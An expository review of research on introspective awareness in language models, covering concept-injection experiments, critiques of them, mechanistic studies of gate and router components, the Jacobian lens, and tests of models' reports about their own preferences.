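Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says that a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions. The first three are accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy means that the description is true. Grounding means that it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate but may not be grounded, because the model may only be repeating what it learned in training. Internality means that the state's influence on the description doesn't run through text the model has already written. A model steered to obsess about a topic may fail this condition, because it could detect the obsession from its own earlier sentences, as any other reader could.

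The last condition is metacognitive representation. Suppose a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then says "love" because the stimulation made that word likely. This report may be accurate, grounded and internal even if the network never represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey therefore requires the network to represent the state itself, before or while it gives the report. He doesn't demonstrate this directly, but he asks yes-or-no questions because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" more likely.

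Other definitions are less strict. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) requires a self-report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, but doesn't require privileged access, so a model that inferred its state from its own transcript could qualify. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from the training data. They tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. A model could pass this test by working out what it would answer, without representing any of its states.

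### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment starts with a list of 50 random words. For each word, he gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply.

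A second language model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers, succeeding on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

Injecting a concept vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and the rate of yes answers didn't rise. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected no injection. The model could then talk about an injected concept, such as bread, without claiming an injection, but it still detected 18% of injections.

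At these rates, a model's report of an injection is much stronger evidence than a denial. Zero false claims in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model reports an injection in 20% of those trials and in 3% of the others. When it reports an injection, the probability that there was one is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or about 87%. When it denies one, that probability falls only from 50% to 45%.

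A model's denials also depend on its training. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removed a direction that makes Gemma3-27B, an open model, refuse requests. Its rate of detecting injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its rate of falsely claiming an injection rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, applied the output matrices of two other models to their middle layers in trials where the models denied an injection. These layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this effect. So a model can deny an injection even when its middle layers show signs of detecting it, much as the model in the logic experiment answers YES to conclusions that a probe correctly classifies as invalid.

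### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts. At its best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, models sometimes name the right concept because injecting a concept makes a model talk about it, whether or not the model has detected anything.

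They also found a stronger tendency to say yes than Lindsey did. During injections at that layer, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16.3% of the time. Both rates were below its rate for the real question, so the tendency explains some of the detection but not all of it. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are very weak evidence.

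Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and nobody edited its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from edited activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. That seems right, but a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether a drug or a suggestion caused it. The result is evidence against the claim that these models can tell that someone injected a thought, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they can tell that something is unusual.

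Their more basic objection concerns Lindsey's fourth condition. Imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, but the rule wouldn't represent an activation *as* an activation. The success rate of a model's reports can't exclude this kind of mechanism. Singh and colleagues would want evidence from inside the network, for example that a supposed monitor also responds to other kinds of abnormal processing and that the monitor's signal affects when the network hedges.

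### Whether something changed, and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the components that produce such reports. Their prompt lists ten labelled words. They either add a concept vector to the activation at one of these words or change nothing, and the model must answer with the label of the changed position or with "none". They take the allowed answer with the highest logit at the first output position, so the model can't use its own earlier text as a clue and nobody has to interpret a free-form reply. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the results for words labelled 0 to 9 in order.

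| Model | Right position after a concept injection | "None" without an injection | Right position after a random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The labels greatly affect LLaMA's answers. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the digits, the model correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

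They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads between runs with and without an injection. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a change. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean run produced false reports of a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position the model names. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's in only 3 to 5%. But restoring the clean gate outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads supplied a position.

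Macar and colleagues also found two stages, but in the MLPs. In Gemma3-27B, many features that each respond weakly to injections suppress a set of gate features that favour the answer "No". Returning the gate features to their uninjected values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When given the start of an affirmative answer, the model could still name the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before, so detecting and naming seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms. Removing whole attention layers had little effect. The apparent conflict with the gate heads probably comes from the difference in tasks, because the ten-position task requires information to travel from the edited word to the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry it there.

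Zou and colleagues think the gating is indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because information about the position isn't enough to produce a report. This inference seems weak, since a fire alarm panel also has one circuit that decides whether to sound and another that shows which room is affected, but this doesn't mean the panel represents its own states.

Zou and colleagues' random-vector control counts against the simplest threshold rule, since random vectors of equal length went undetected. They also take it to show that the mechanism responds to *what* is injected. But they had kept only the 300 concepts that the model located best in earlier trials and hadn't selected the random vectors, so unselected concepts would make a fairer comparison. The injections were also very large, at three to six times the length of the original activation, and were made in the first or fourth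 layer, which comes close to overwriting the word. However, the models found the position at most 11% of the time when the word was replaced with the concept's name and nothing was injected.

### What counts as the true state

The researcher in these experiments knows exactly which vector was injected, and at which layer and position. But to mark the answer "bread" as correct, the researcher must also assume that the vector is a thought about bread. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may have other meanings for the model. They are taken from the model when it is about to discuss bread, so they could represent a plan to talk about bread, or the information that a user has just asked about it.

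Lindsey interprets the vectors in two ways. In another experiment, he wrote a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he added the bread vector to the activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, but adding the vector afterwards had no such effect. Lindsey treats the vector as an intention here and as a thought in the main experiment, although he made it the same way in both.

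Some vectors have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with strong random vectors, and it detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals. It said these vectors were about things like mirrors or Pennsylvania. Lindsey suspects that it made these answers up, but he can't show that they are wrong without knowing what the vectors mean.

The table shows what is left of each result if we stop assuming that the vectors are about anything.

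| Result | With the assumption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model notices an injected thought | Its answer depends on whether someone changed an activation, with the text held fixed |
| Naming | It recognizes what the thought is about | A vector made from a prompt about bread makes it more likely to answer "bread" |
| Location | It finds where the thought is | Its answer depends on which position's activation someone changed |
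| Claiming a word as its own | It remembers an intention | Its claim to have meant a word depends on earlier activations as well as on the text |

Detection and location are almost unaffected, because "the activation at position 6 changed" is true or false whatever that activation represents. Naming can no longer be accurate, because there is no fact for "bread" to match, but Lederman and Mahowald had already given good reasons to discount it. The indirect case for metacognitive representation is also weaker, because we can't say that the model represents "a thought about love" if we don't know that there was such a thought.

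Dispositionalists can accept everything in the last column, although these dispositions appear only after edits that ordinary users can't make. Realists get good causal evidence about a state, but they can describe that state only as "changed". Neither group gets much evidence about states that arise without edits, because an edit may activate pathways that are inactive in normal runs.

### Representations a model is ready to put into words

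With a general way to read activations, researchers would not have to assign meanings to vectors by hand. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts to find the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues call these representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that, in one theory of consciousness, makes a small share of the brain's information available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

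This reading can't independently check every self-report. If the lens labels an activation "France" because it tends to make the model say "France", we learn little when the model says it is thinking about France. Other uses of the activation are better evidence. According to Anthropic, once "France" appears in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, none of which is the label itself.

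Anthropic also reports that preventing Claude from using its J-space left ordinary conversation intact but removed its higher-order abilities. Most of what the model does, including correct grammar and simple recall, doesn't involve the J-space. If that is right, even a model's best answers about itself could leave out most of its internal states. A researcher could test whether the validity direction in the logic experiment lies outside the J-space, which might explain why the model's answer never reflects the verdict.

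The outside assessment is not wholly independent. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), on several rounds of discussion with Lindsey. The work was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions.

### Reports about dispositions

Researchers can check some self-reports without reading activations. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose things such as flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person had five randomly chosen weights for attributes such as price or size, and the models saw choices based on those weights but not the weights themselves. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated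 at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the researchers estimated from the models' choices. Before this training, the models' answers were uncorrelated with those weights, so general knowledge of what people want doesn't explain the result.

Here the true state is a pattern in the model's choices, so a dispositionalist can accept the reports as fairly accurate without interpreting any vector. Realists will also want to know how the model produced the reports. It might have monitored the process that makes its choices, or it might have recalled a separate fact about its preferences that was stored during training. Plunkett and colleagues leave both possibilities open.
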